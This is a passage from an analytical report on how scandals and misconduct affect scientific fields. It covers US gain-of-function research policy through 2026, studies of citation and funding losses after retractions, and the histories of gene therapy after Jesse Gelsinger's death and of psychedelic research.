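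The dispute exposed the lack of a general United States policy on creating pathogens that could cause a pandemic, which Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In March 2012 the government ordered closer review of federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if researchers could expect it to have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. The policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments, but it held research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than research that risked much less.

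A stricter rule followed in February 2013, covering only work likely to make flu viruses carrying H5N1's virulent surface gene spread through the air between mammals. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, had to review each proposal, and NIH could fund it only if it met seven conditions. For example, the research question had to matter greatly to public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it. The virus also had to be one that could evolve naturally. Epstein considers this condition the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus is very unlikely to arise in nature, it threatens people only if the laboratory that made it loses control of it, so the research creates a danger and offers almost no protection. In August 2013 the department extended the rule to H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun killing people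 in China. The rule remained the model for later American policies.

Until then, virology had faced limited consequences. A small group had stopped one kind of experiment for a year, and the government had then introduced a rule that applied to a few laboratories.

### The laboratory accidents of 2014

In June 2014 dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, may have been exposed to live anthrax. On 1 July six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. News then broke that the CDC had shipped out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. None of these accidents involved Kawaoka, Fouchier or a pathogen that scientists had made more dangerous, but they happened in laboratories that should have had the country's best safety procedures.

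Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, had already co-written a paper arguing that each experiment on a potential pandemic virus carries a small but real risk of starting an outbreak, based on data on how often laboratory workers catch the pathogens they study. Some prominent virologists replied that he had misread the data and exaggerated the danger. In July 2014, with the accidents in the news, Lipsitch and about twenty others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of them wanted a moratorium, and others thought that was too hostile to experiments. As the Cambridge Working Group, they issued a statement asking scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. Hundreds of scientists signed it.

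Hundreds also signed a reply from a group called Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka. They held that such work was essential and that researchers could do it safely, but that nobody could accurately weigh its risks against its benefits because its results were so often unexpected. The Columbia University virologist Vincent Racaniello, who set up the group's website, said more bluntly on a podcast, "You cannot tell scientists what to work on". A colleague on the same podcast wondered whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like".

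On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Agency heads could exempt a project if public health or national security urgently required it. Epstein says explicitly that the pause was a response to the accidents. He contrasts it with a September 2014 policy on universities' duties, which had been out in draft since 2013, before the accidents.

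The 2014 pause is poor evidence of what the bird-flu experiments alone did to virology, because without the accidents, the narrow rule of 2013 might have stood for years. The H5N1 dispute probably did determine which research was paused. Mishandled anthrax and forgotten smallpox are not obvious reasons to stop experiments that alter flu viruses, but by 2014 critics and officials had already identified those experiments as the ones in which a similar lapse would be worst.

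During the three-year pause, the National Academies held two symposia, the contractor Gryphon Scientific analysed risks and benefits, and the biosecurity board made recommendations. In December 2017 the health department introduced a new review system, usually called P3CO, and NIH could again fund the work. A department committee, whose members remained anonymous, now had to assess proposals for work that might create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

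### Covid-19 and the rules that followed

Covid-19 first appeared in Wuhan, a few miles from an institute that had used NIH money to study coronaviruses. Nobody has settled whether the virus passed to people from animals or escaped through a laboratory accident. The virologist Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona told Undark in 2024 that an accident was plausible but not probable, given the data supporting an animal origin. Many other experts acknowledge that an accident is possible. Scientists also dispute whether any of the Wuhan experiments counted as gain-of-function research. In November 2026, Nishant Sirohi, whose analysis accompanies Patnaik (2026), still described the origin as unresolved in *Beyond Fauci*.

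Suspicion of a laboratory leak was enough to change policy. Early in the pandemic, distinguished scientists published letters in leading journals dismissing the idea. Fauci and Francis Collins, then NIH's director, took part in private discussions in which participants acknowledged that a leak was possible, and the public learned of these more than a year later, through a lawsuit. Undark reports that by 2021 many people thought there was a cover-up, and laboratory safety had become a partisan issue. Republicans in Congress and in three states proposed limits on gain-of-function research, and Florida passed a law in 2023. In May 2024 the Biden administration suspended the grants of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute and failed to meet reporting requirements. Democrats on the committee that questioned its president stressed that they had found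 no evidence that its research started the pandemic.

That same month, the White House published a policy covering more pathogens and experiments. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a reprint from *Science*, attributes the policy to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan. The policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before. People on both sides of the debate responded well. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, although he disliked its lack of transparency. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who had long warned against impeding useful research, was also largely positive. Epstein is more critical of one change, the removal of the requirement that the virus could plausibly arise in nature.

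The government withdrew its support for the 2024 policy before anyone could see how it worked. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the office took more than fourteen months. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises American legislators, could not say whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. By then NIH had given its grantees less than two weeks to report any affected work, according to Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

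The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), goes beyond the extra review that earlier policies required. It forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that either seeks any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing the hosts it can infect, helping it to resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban has no list of pathogens and applies to bacteria and fungi as well as viruses. Work that only might lead to one of the outcomes needs a favourable review from a new independent body. Researchers who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result of the forbidden kind can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for research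 in "countries of concern". It does not ban privately funded experiments, which would take new legislation, and it largely exempts purely computational work.

The funding ban came with the policy, but the system for applying it was still incomplete in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The guidance was due within 120 days of the policy's date, or by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the policy as a future change and the flagged projects as on hold, and it listed no NIH guidance.

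The consensus of 2024 has not lasted. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the new policy as the first explicit ban on research that could significantly endanger American lives. The American Society for Microbiology objected that it would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Lipsitch had cautiously supported the 2025 order, but SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that officials could apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thinks the government intended it to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease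 research.

### How the restrictions affected research

Very few people do the experiments that caused the dispute. Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest kind, and NIH told Undark in 2024 that it was funding no such studies. But "gain of function" describes a routine technique, which scientists also use to develop vaccines and to engineer viruses that attack cancers. The 2013 rule included a footnote warning of this ambiguity, and Epstein thinks it complicated policy and public debate for the next decade. Heritable editing has a much clearer boundary, which is whether someone implants an edited embryo, so a ban on it doesn't affect other geneticists. A rule about dangerous gains of function requires somebody to judge each experiment, and a nervous official may interpret the rule broadly.

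The 2014 pause held up a large number of influenza projects, including some that later turned out to be low-risk. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois lost a few months on a grant for work with a flu strain he describes as low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he had not proposed to create a new virus. He suspects the grant reviewers misunderstood his work.

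The government paused research again in 2025. According to 科技导报, a Chinese science journal, about half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Others studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. Tuberculosis researchers had no part in the bird-flu experiments and no plausible link to Covid-19. Suspicion had spread from a few experiments on one virus to much of infectious-disease research.

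Review can also stop a project by taking too long. In February 2022 a team applied to NIH to study mutations that appeared to help the Covid virus thrive in people. The team planned to use a weakened form of the original virus, which it thought could not compete with the strains already circulating. The expert panel wanted to fund the study, but NIH sent it to the P3CO committee. The team spent hundreds of hours preparing documents without a template and submitted them in January 2024. In July the committee turned the project down, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. This account comes only from the lead scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously. Imperiale could not tell from the description whether the work deserved special review, but he had no doubt that the process was too slow.

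All these researchers lost time or money because officials stopped their work. The evidence for a chilling effect, in which researchers avoid work that nobody has stopped, consists mainly of virologists' own accounts. The most detailed comes from Seema Lakdawala, now at Emory University. As a postdoctoral researcher at NIH in 2014, she spent about a month searching freezers for misplaced samples, in what she compares to a witch hunt. When she opened her own laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh the next year, she cut back her work on dangerous pathogens. In 2017 she received some weakened bird-flu viruses. The university's biosafety officers mistook them for tightly regulated agents and brought the police to confiscate them, and the FBI called soon afterwards. Lakdawala hired a lawyer, and she says the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous. The university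 says it followed proper procedures. Lakdawala now avoids anything that might put her in that position again, and she believes many colleagues do the same.

Her Emory colleague Anice Lowen says that funders and reviewers change what they expect without any change in the written rules, sometimes after bad press. Doctoral students suffer most, because they can be two or three years into a project before they learn that they may not be able to publish it. Goodrum says that fear of harassment has made many virologists reluctant even to speak in public about these questions.

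These witnesses have an interest in the outcome. Lipsitch complains that opponents of regulation keep publishing very similar articles that treat the matter as one for virologists alone. But Lakdawala describes a change in her own research, not just a worry about other people's, and the episode that reinforced that change was unrelated to the transmission experiments. Her case is better evidence of a chilling effect than anything from gene editing after 2018, though it does not show how common such decisions were.

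Researchers with American affiliations contributed to roughly half of the published gain-of-function studies, according to a 2023 review. They had evidently not abandoned such methods, but a single share for the whole period can't show whether their output fell after 2014 or whether the work will move to countries with looser rules, as Baric worries.

### Were the rules overdue, or did they harm preparedness?

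Laboratory accidents are common enough to matter. Undark cites a report that counted more than 2,300 laboratory-acquired infections between 1979 and 2015, and more than 300 in the first two decades of this century, eight of them fatal. Most pathogens a worker might catch endanger only a few people, but a new flu that spreads easily could endanger millions who have not agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the published paper. In 2011 the United States had no general policy for experiments that could create such a virus.

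Critics say the policies that followed accomplished little. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports a long-standing complaint that they failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained internal messages about one decision to let experiments proceed (*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*). A commentary on the 2024 policy from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health also called existing restrictions insufficient.

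People worried about preparedness point out that H5N1 is still circulating. In 2024 it appeared in American dairy cattle for the first time and infected more than 60 people in the country. The virologist Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University says the 2011 experiments are useful for responding to the virus. The two groups found different mutations, but the important ones affected the same surface protein. Researchers now check that protein in new H5N1 strains and prioritize worrying ones for vaccine development. Kawaoka adds that his work showed why countries should stockpile bird-flu vaccine.

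Lipsitch doubts that laboratory mutations reveal much about what will happen in nature. He cites a drug-resistant flu that spread worldwide in the late 2000s. Virologists had earlier put one of its mutations into a common flu strain and found that it crippled the virus. As that strain kept evolving outside the laboratory, the same mutation became an advantage. He also denies that the H5N1 experiments produced anything new to help develop countermeasures for people. Imperiale, who voted to publish them, now suggests that health authorities might simply stockpile vaccine as a hedge.

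There is a strong case for strict rules on the few experiments that could give a dangerous virus the ability to spread between people. Their benefits are uncertain, their worst outcome is catastrophic, and so few laboratories do them that a ban would affect little of the field's work. But the case does not extend to research on seasonal flu, treatable tuberculosis or antibodies, because stopping these projects delays useful research and hardly reduces the risk of a pandemic. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports a warning from infectious-disease specialists that the 2026 policy could weaken preparedness by limiting carefully regulated research. They will probably be right if the review body reads the policy's seven outcomes broadly, but the damage could be modest if it clears low-risk work within the intended 90 days.

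Some later restrictions have even less to do with enhanced viruses. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NIH revived the network but forbade its members to look for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction researchers consider at odds with the network's purpose. Collecting viruses in the wild differs from making them more transmissible, although both featured in arguments about Wuhan. Rules have not tightened everywhere, however. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy from August, proposes to cover all biological hazards but remove red tape for low-risk research.

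### Did virologists' resistance bring harsher rules?

Virologists rejected a call for risk assessment in 2014, and twelve years later the government banned funding for part of their work. One could conclude that they brought the ban on themselves, and some critics of the field reason this way. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University biologist who co-founded the pressure group Biosafety Now, says that insiders spent years making policies designed not to hinder research. He and others believe that research caused a pandemic that killed millions and that nothing changed afterwards. "So of course we're yelling," he says. Nickels and a colleague were among the scientists whom Senator Rand Paul's office consulted on a bill that would give an independent board a veto over risky federally funded research. A Senate committee approved the bill in September 2024. On this account, virologists refused to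 bargain with moderate critics such as Lipsitch and then faced critics who wanted much more.

The earlier history does not fit this account very well. In 2012 the flu researchers voluntarily paused their work for a year, and the government wrote a rule they could accept. The much broader pause of 2014 came anyway, because of other people's accidents. The statement by Scientists for Science does not explain that pause either, since it came only three months before the White House acted, and its signatories were defending their work against restrictions already under discussion. Virologists' resistance had not made agreement impossible by 2024, since Lipsitch and Gronvall both found much to like in that year's policy. A new president then ordered its replacement. The American Society for Microbiology did oppose Paul's bill, but partly by arguing that agencies were already carrying out the new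 policy.

A pandemic that killed millions and began near a coronavirus laboratory would have led to demands for tough rules however virologists had behaved in 2014. Separating the effect of the pandemic from the effect of their behavior would require comparing the United States with a country where virologists had accepted strict limits early and politicians later suspected a laboratory leak just as strongly.

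Prominent scientists probably did more harm by how they handled that suspicion than by their earlier defence of gain-of-function research. Laura Kahn, a former Princeton research scholar and an adviser to Biosafety Now, argues that they made the idea of a leak taboo when they should have asked whether their own field could have been responsible. They may well have been right that the virus came from animals. But once the public learned that senior officials had privately acknowledged that a leak was possible, people trusted virologists' assurances about safety less, including those from virologists who had taken no part in the private discussions.

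## How far do citations, papers and funding fall after scientific misconduct?

The gene editing scandal coincided with a boom in CRISPR medicine, and the virology scandal with laboratory accidents and then a pandemic. Across hundreds of cases, such coincidences should partly cancel out. Retractions provide that many cases, and their effects can be studied because journals date them and usually give a reason, while databases record what researchers cited before and after. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues used retractions to test whether sound research suffers when a paper on a similar topic is discredited (*Retractions*, 2014; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2015). They found a modest loss of citations and a much larger fall in new papers and grants.

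### How the comparison works

Azoulay and colleagues started with 1,104 biomedical papers that journals had retracted by the end of 2009 and sorted them by what the retraction implied for the findings. In 589 cases the findings were worthless, usually because of faked data but sometimes because of an honest mistake. In 289 cases they were doubtful, for instance because nobody could replicate them. In 202 cases they still stood, and the journal had retracted the paper for another reason, such as plagiarism or publishing the same article twice. The researchers could not find the reasons for the remaining 24 retractions.

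Azoulay and colleagues used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers that suggests related articles, to find research on the same topics as the retracted papers. The suggestions depend heavily on keywords, which professional indexers assign without consulting the authors. The researchers counted a paper as nearby if PubMed listed it as related to a retracted paper, it came out before the retraction, and the two papers had no authors in common.

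Citations to any paper eventually dwindle, so a fall after the retraction wouldn't show that the retraction caused it. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared each nearby paper with controls, the articles printed immediately before and after it in the same issue. These were equally old and had passed the same editors, but they usually covered a different topic. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose nearby papers fall from 10 citations a year to 7.5 while their controls fall from 10 to 8. Ageing alone would have brought the nearby papers down to 8, so the researchers would attribute the remaining drop of half a citation, about 6% of 8, to the retraction.

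This is right only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the retraction. Nobody can observe that, but the study found no discernible difference in their trends in the years before the retraction. So these topics were apparently not already in decline when the misconduct or mistake came to light.

### A small loss for each paper

The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations relative to controls, and the roughly 60,000 nearby papers lost 5.7%. The gap widened over the ten years that Azoulay and colleagues plotted, with no sign of recovery. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that the earlier papers of authors who had a paper retracted lost 6.9% of their citations a year. The samples differ, but strangers who worked on the same topic seem to have lost almost as large a share of their citations as the retracted authors lost on their other work.

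Any one researcher would hardly notice this loss. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that each nearby paper loses 0.173 citations a year, or about one every six years. But an average field, as they define it, contains about 59 such papers, which together lose about 10 citations a year. They estimate the total loss per field at 75 citations, which implies about seven years of losses at that rate. This is equivalent to removing one paper in the top 7% for long-run citations from the field.

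Citations to related papers did not fall when the retracted findings still stood. If the findings were worthless, citations fell by 14.4% in the fastest-growing quarter of fields and by 3.4% in the others. The drop was concentrated in papers less than about four years old and in those closest in topic to the retracted paper.

Many retractions come in series, for example because one fraudster wrote several papers. When Azoulay and colleagues kept only the earliest retraction in each case, the loss was 3.7%, so the headline figure probably overstates the harm from a single discredited paper.

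### A larger fall in new papers and grants

Citations to old papers are a weak measure of whether people still enter a field, so Azoulay and colleagues counted the new papers on each topic every year, and the NIH grants behind them, and compared these with the counts for the topics of neighbouring articles in the same journal issues. They did this only for retractions that left the findings worthless.

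In the statistical model, a coefficient of *b* means that the retraction multiplied the outcome by e^*b*, so a coefficient of −0.309 means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.309), or about 27%. The other estimates convert the same way, and the ranges below follow from the standard errors.

| Yearly outcome in the affected field | Coefficient | Estimated fall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers | −0.309 | 27% | 11–39% |
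| New papers very close to the retracted one | −0.433 | 35% | 10–53% |
| Number of NIH grants | −1.152 | 68% | 61–75% |
| NIH grant money | −1.363 | 74% | 66–81% |

These effects also grew over time and did not reverse. They help explain the lost citations, because when fewer new papers appear on a topic, fewer can cite the old ones.

The funding estimate combines the decisions of funders with those of researchers, because the study counted a grant towards a field only if it led to a paper in that field within three years. A scientist who kept her grant but moved to another topic would lower the figure as much as one whose application NIH had turned down. The data cannot separate these cases, so the fall of three-quarters does not show that NIH cut its support for these fields by that much.

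The money was not necessarily lost to science. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell where researchers went. If those researchers moved to equally promising topics, science may have lost little overall. Still, the sums that moved could easily exceed the money wasted on the bad research. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* put NIH's direct spending on papers retracted for misconduct at about $58 million between 1992 and 2012, or roughly $390,000 per paper. The average affected field in the study by Azoulay and colleagues received about $5 million a year, so even a tenth of one year's funding would be more than NIH spent on the average retracted paper.

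Fields lost more citations when the culprit was the first author, often a student or postdoctoral researcher, than when it was the last author, who usually runs the laboratory. This suggests that fields don't shrink simply because a disgraced laboratory head leaves and stops training people.

### Stigma or learning?

Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate stigma from learning in two ways. They first compared the effects of deliberate deception and honest mistakes. Nearby papers lost 7.8% of their citations after deception and, on average, none after an honest mistake. This suggests stigma, because a researcher who cares only about the science should react similarly to both if the findings are worthless either way.

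However, a fraud can also reveal more about a field than a mistake does. If somebody had to invent the data, perhaps honest work on the problem was getting nowhere. Colleagues may also reasonably suspect that other papers in the field are fraudulent, whereas a contaminated sample is more likely to be an isolated problem. Azoulay and colleagues consider both possibilities but argue that they fit poorly with the large losses in fast-growing fields, which don't look exhausted. But a young field has fewer independent results, so one discredited paper may remove a larger part of what people thought they knew. The effect of intent is also less clear than it first appears, because the estimated loss in cases of uncertain intent was about as large as in proven fraud, though the estimate for uncertain cases was much less precise.

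The other test compares universities with companies. Azoulay and colleagues assumed that company scientists care less about their standing among academics and will pursue a topic as long as it might yield a product. Academic and company authors avoided citing the retracted papers to the same degree, but academics cited nearby papers 5.3% less, while company authors cited them only 0.6% less. If the science had become less promising, company authors should have avoided the nearby papers too.

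This is better evidence for stigma than the comparison of fraud with mistakes, but it has weaknesses. Only about a tenth of the citations came from companies, so the estimate for companies is imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a 5% loss to a 4% gain, although the study reports that the difference between companies and academics is statistically significant. Academics also hardly penalised nearby papers that a patent had cited. Perhaps a paper's practical use gives readers an independent reason to believe it, which would suggest learning rather than stigma.

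Companies evidently also react to retractions beyond the discredited paper, at least when choosing partners. *Innovations and (Shocks to) Industry-Academia Collaboration* (Jiao, Lyandres and Ren, 2026) studied Chinese listed firms between 2009 and 2022 and found that they formed fewer new university partnerships after retractions at the universities they already worked with. The estimated short-run fall ranges from 26% to 85%, which is too wide a range to rely on any single figure. The paper is inconsistent about existing partnerships, as its abstract describes disruption but its introduction reports that partners became 5–6% more likely to keep collaborating. Firms may have been judging a university's reliability rather than protecting their own reputations.

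Among nearby papers published after the discredited one, those that had cited it lost 14.8% of their citations, while the rest lost about 2%, which could be chance. This difference looks like learning, but older nearby papers, which could not have relied on the discredited one, lost about 7% if it had not cited them. Those it had cited gained about 6%, perhaps because researchers went back to earlier, sounder work. The 7% loss fits stigma, but it also fits a general loss of confidence in the topic.

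Stigma and learning probably both contribute to the decline. In the 2012 version of their paper, Azoulay and colleagues said they could not rule out learning, and in the final version they claim only that stigma accounts for at least part of the damage. Azoulay also told MIT News that fraud and error might differ in ways related to the potential for further research (*Should scientists handle retractions differently?*). These data can't show how much of the decline is due to stigma.

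### Contrary results and newer data

No one seems to have directly replicated the study with more recent retractions. The main contrary result is from *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues, 2016), which examined papers related to 2,659 retractions from all disciplines, such as the paper that shared the most references with each retracted one. The related papers did no worse than their controls, and Shuai and colleagues concluded that the penalty is limited to the papers and authors responsible.

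Their method could easily have missed a loss of 6%. They compared medians, and the median related paper received about five citations after the retraction, so a 6% loss would be less than a third of a citation. More than a quarter of the retractions they classified were for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and Azoulay and colleagues also found no harm to nearby papers from retractions of that kind.

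Shuai and colleagues also tested whether a topic's share of all papers fell after its retractions rose, and found almost no effect. But they tested only ten topics, all as broad as "cancer", "protein" and "gene". A fraud about one protein could end work in a niche of sixty papers without noticeably changing cancer's share of all papers. The two studies are therefore compatible. Retractions can damage narrow specialties, but there is no good evidence that they damage whole disciplines.

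Two newer findings are harder to reconcile with large spillovers, because both stigma and learning require people to know about the retraction. In their randomised trial, *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre sent almost 250,000 emails telling authors that they had cited a retracted paper. Of the 15,667 who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions. Over the following year, papers in the notified group received about as many new citations as those in the control group.

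Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a similar result from 2026. Hugo Studd of the University of Aberdeen and three colleagues followed 172 clinical trials by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached warnings to 79 others, but this had little apparent effect on citations. If a retraction doesn't deter people from citing the retracted paper, it is unlikely to deter them from citing related papers.

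These results do not refute the earlier study. DeVito and colleagues wrote only to people who had cited a retracted paper, so they missed anyone who had heard about the problem and avoided the paper. Journals took an average of five years to act on Asemi's trials, by which time citations were probably declining anyway. A few well-informed people, such as laboratory heads and grant reviewers, could also steer a field away from a topic even if most authors were unaware of the problem, though nobody has shown that this happens.

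Retractions have also become much more common. They affected about one paper in ten thousand in the period Azoulay and colleagues studied. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found that the rate doubles about every five years, which would make retractions roughly ten times as common now as in 2009. A typical retraction may therefore attract less attention than it once did, and the older estimates may overstate its effect on neighbouring research today.

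### Unethical research with sound results

The retraction study provides very little evidence about acts like He Jiankui's. Only nine of its 1,104 retractions were for missing or faulty ethics approval. Azoulay and colleagues classified the findings as sound in five of these cases and doubtful in the other four, so none entered the analysis of new papers and funding. He Jiankui's experiment could not have appeared in such data because no journal published it.

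Retractions that left the findings sound produced no spillover, which supports the conclusion that a retraction notice alone does not harm a topic when it gives readers no reason to doubt the findings. The result does not show that unethical research with valid results leaves related work unharmed, because plagiarism and duplicate publication account for 168 of the 202 retractions in that group. Few people outside a specialty care about those offences, whereas the edited babies were news around the world.

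Publicity may make the fall in citations much larger. Shuai and colleagues separately examined 30 scientists whose misconduct the media had made well known. After the retraction, the median scientist in this group received 31% as many citations as before, compared with 54% for all those who had falsified or fabricated data. Journalists may simply have covered the worst frauds, and the figures are for the culprits rather than other researchers in their field. Still, they suggest that the effects of ordinary retractions are a poor guide to those of a public scandal.

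A better test of stigma uses misconduct that is well publicised but has no bearing on whether the research is true. *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research* (Widmann, Rose and Chugunova, 2023) follows the earlier papers of 212 scientists at American universities after accusations of sexual misconduct became public, and compares those papers with other articles from the same journal issues. It uses a newer form of difference-in-differences that remains reliable when the effect varies with the year of the event.

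Citations to the accused scientists' work fell about as much as other studies had found for the earlier work of authors with a retracted paper. New information about the quality of the work can hardly explain this drop, so scientists do sometimes withhold citations for other reasons. The whole decline came from the accused scientists' former co-authors and the co-authors of those co-authors. Researchers with more distant ties did not seem to react, even though newspapers had covered nearly every case.

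Widmann and colleagues measured stigma against the accused, but not whether innocent people working on the same topics also lost citations. If distant colleagues do not penalise the accused scientist's own papers, they seem unlikely to penalise a stranger's papers on the same subject. The exception would be an act that outsiders blame on the subject itself, as they might with edited embryos or engineered viruses but would not with sexual harassment.

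## Has one person's act ever stopped a field?

No single act alone stopped gene therapy, psychedelic medicine, stem-cell research or experiments meant to cool the climate. People often say that one person halted each of these fields, though they began saying it of the climate experiments more recently. The history of each field can test such claims, at least roughly, but averages over hundreds of retractions can't. Gene therapy and psychedelic medicine did go through long declines, but both also had serious problems that the scandal had not caused.

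### Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually with a modified virus. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He was the eighteenth person to receive the virus, according to the history magazine Distillations. Earlier participants had developed flu-like symptoms. Gelsinger became disoriented and jaundiced within a day, his organs failed, and four days after the injection doctors declared him brain dead.

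Although the death was an accident, the team's earlier conduct was deliberate. The researchers had failed to disclose side effects in earlier patients and deaths among monkeys. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* recounts that two rhesus monkeys in animal tests had suffered a fatal destruction of liver cells similar to what happened to Gelsinger. James Wilson, whose laboratory developed the treatment, also had a financial stake in the work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended research at Wilson's institute in January 2000. *Scientific American* reports that the agency cited repeated and deliberate violations of the trial's protocol and barred Wilson and the institute from human trials for at least five years.

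*Gene therapies development*, which counted 2,335 trials worldwide between 1989 and 2015, found that new trials reached a peak of 117 in 1999, the year Gelsinger died, so the field was not already shrinking. The next peak, of 120, came in 2008. That gap seems to fit the claim in Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025). But the count also fell between 2009 and 2012, before climbing to 163 in 2015. No death as notorious as Gelsinger's explains that fall, so trial numbers evidently go down for other reasons too.

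One such reason appeared in 2002. Doctors in Europe had been treating children born without a working immune system, and the treatment succeeded at first. But between 2002 and 2004, five of 20 children developed leukaemia because the virus used in the treatment had inserted itself next to a cancer-causing gene, and one of them died (Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*). *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that in January 2003, after the second case, the FDA halted every American trial that used this type of virus in blood stem cells, and that it eased the ban in April. A promising haemophilia trial also stopped because patients' immune systems appeared to react to the treatment (The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)*).

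The European doctors used a different virus from Wilson's, on a different disease. Their patients would have developed leukaemia even if Gelsinger had never enrolled in Philadelphia, and regulators would still have reacted. Gelsinger's death was the field's main bad news for only about three years, until the leukaemia cases. Guangping Gao, who worked on vectors at Pennsylvania at the time, told Science News that the field entered a "five-to-10-year dark age" after both the death and the leukaemia cases.

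Soon after the death, and before the leukaemia cases, the science writer Stephen Hall complained in MIT Technology Review of extraordinary hype and "extraordinarily unimpressive results". Wilson later said that the death hastened a fall from favour that was coming anyway (Scientific American's *Tribulations of a Trial*). He has an obvious interest in believing this, but Hall had no such interest.

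It is harder to say how much money the field lost. Wilson remembers a "precipitous decline in enthusiasm" for supporting it, but that doesn't measure the loss. Some of the work moved from patients back to the laboratory. With a grant from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, Wilson's group identified 120 new viruses that could carry genes with less risk of an immune reaction, and sent them to 700 investigators worldwide. Safer vectors became available from 2007, according to *20 Years of Legislation*. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, for a rare metabolic disease (*Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*), and the FDA approved Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, in late 2017 (PLOS (2019)).

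Wilson's team probably slowed gene therapy down, especially before 2002. But a good part of the slowdown happened because researchers learned from Gelsinger's death that a vector they had considered reasonably safe could kill. Continuing as before would have been reckless. Any stigma fell on a field that had a real technical problem to solve, and trials recovered as researchers solved it.

### Psychedelic medicine after Timothy Leary

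In the 1950s many psychiatrists thought LSD, a hallucinogenic (or psychedelic) drug, could improve psychotherapy, especially for alcoholics. More than 40,000 people received it between 1950 and 1965, according to *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* (Petranker, Anderson and Farb, 2020). In 1963 Harvard dismissed two psychologists who studied psychedelics, Timothy Leary and Richard Alpert, amid concern that their research had turned into heavy informal drug use with colleagues and students.

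The historian Matthew Oram, who has gone through the FDA's files, argues in *Prohibited or regulated?* (Oram, 2016) that the American government never prohibited LSD research and did more to support it than people realise. This contradicts the popular account, in which LSD spread into the youth counterculture, politicians panicked, and prohibition ended a promising line of medicine. Petranker and colleagues give roughly this account, listing misuse by prominent researchers among the causes of a global prohibition in 1971 that suppressed publications for decades.

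Oram puts much more weight on a drug law that Congress passed in October 1962, months before Leary's dismissal. Congress was responding to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Until then, a manufacturer could give an experimental drug to almost any qualified doctor who promised to do research with it. The law required a sponsor to file detailed evidence and a research plan with the FDA, and it barred anyone from marketing a drug without controlled trials showing that it worked.

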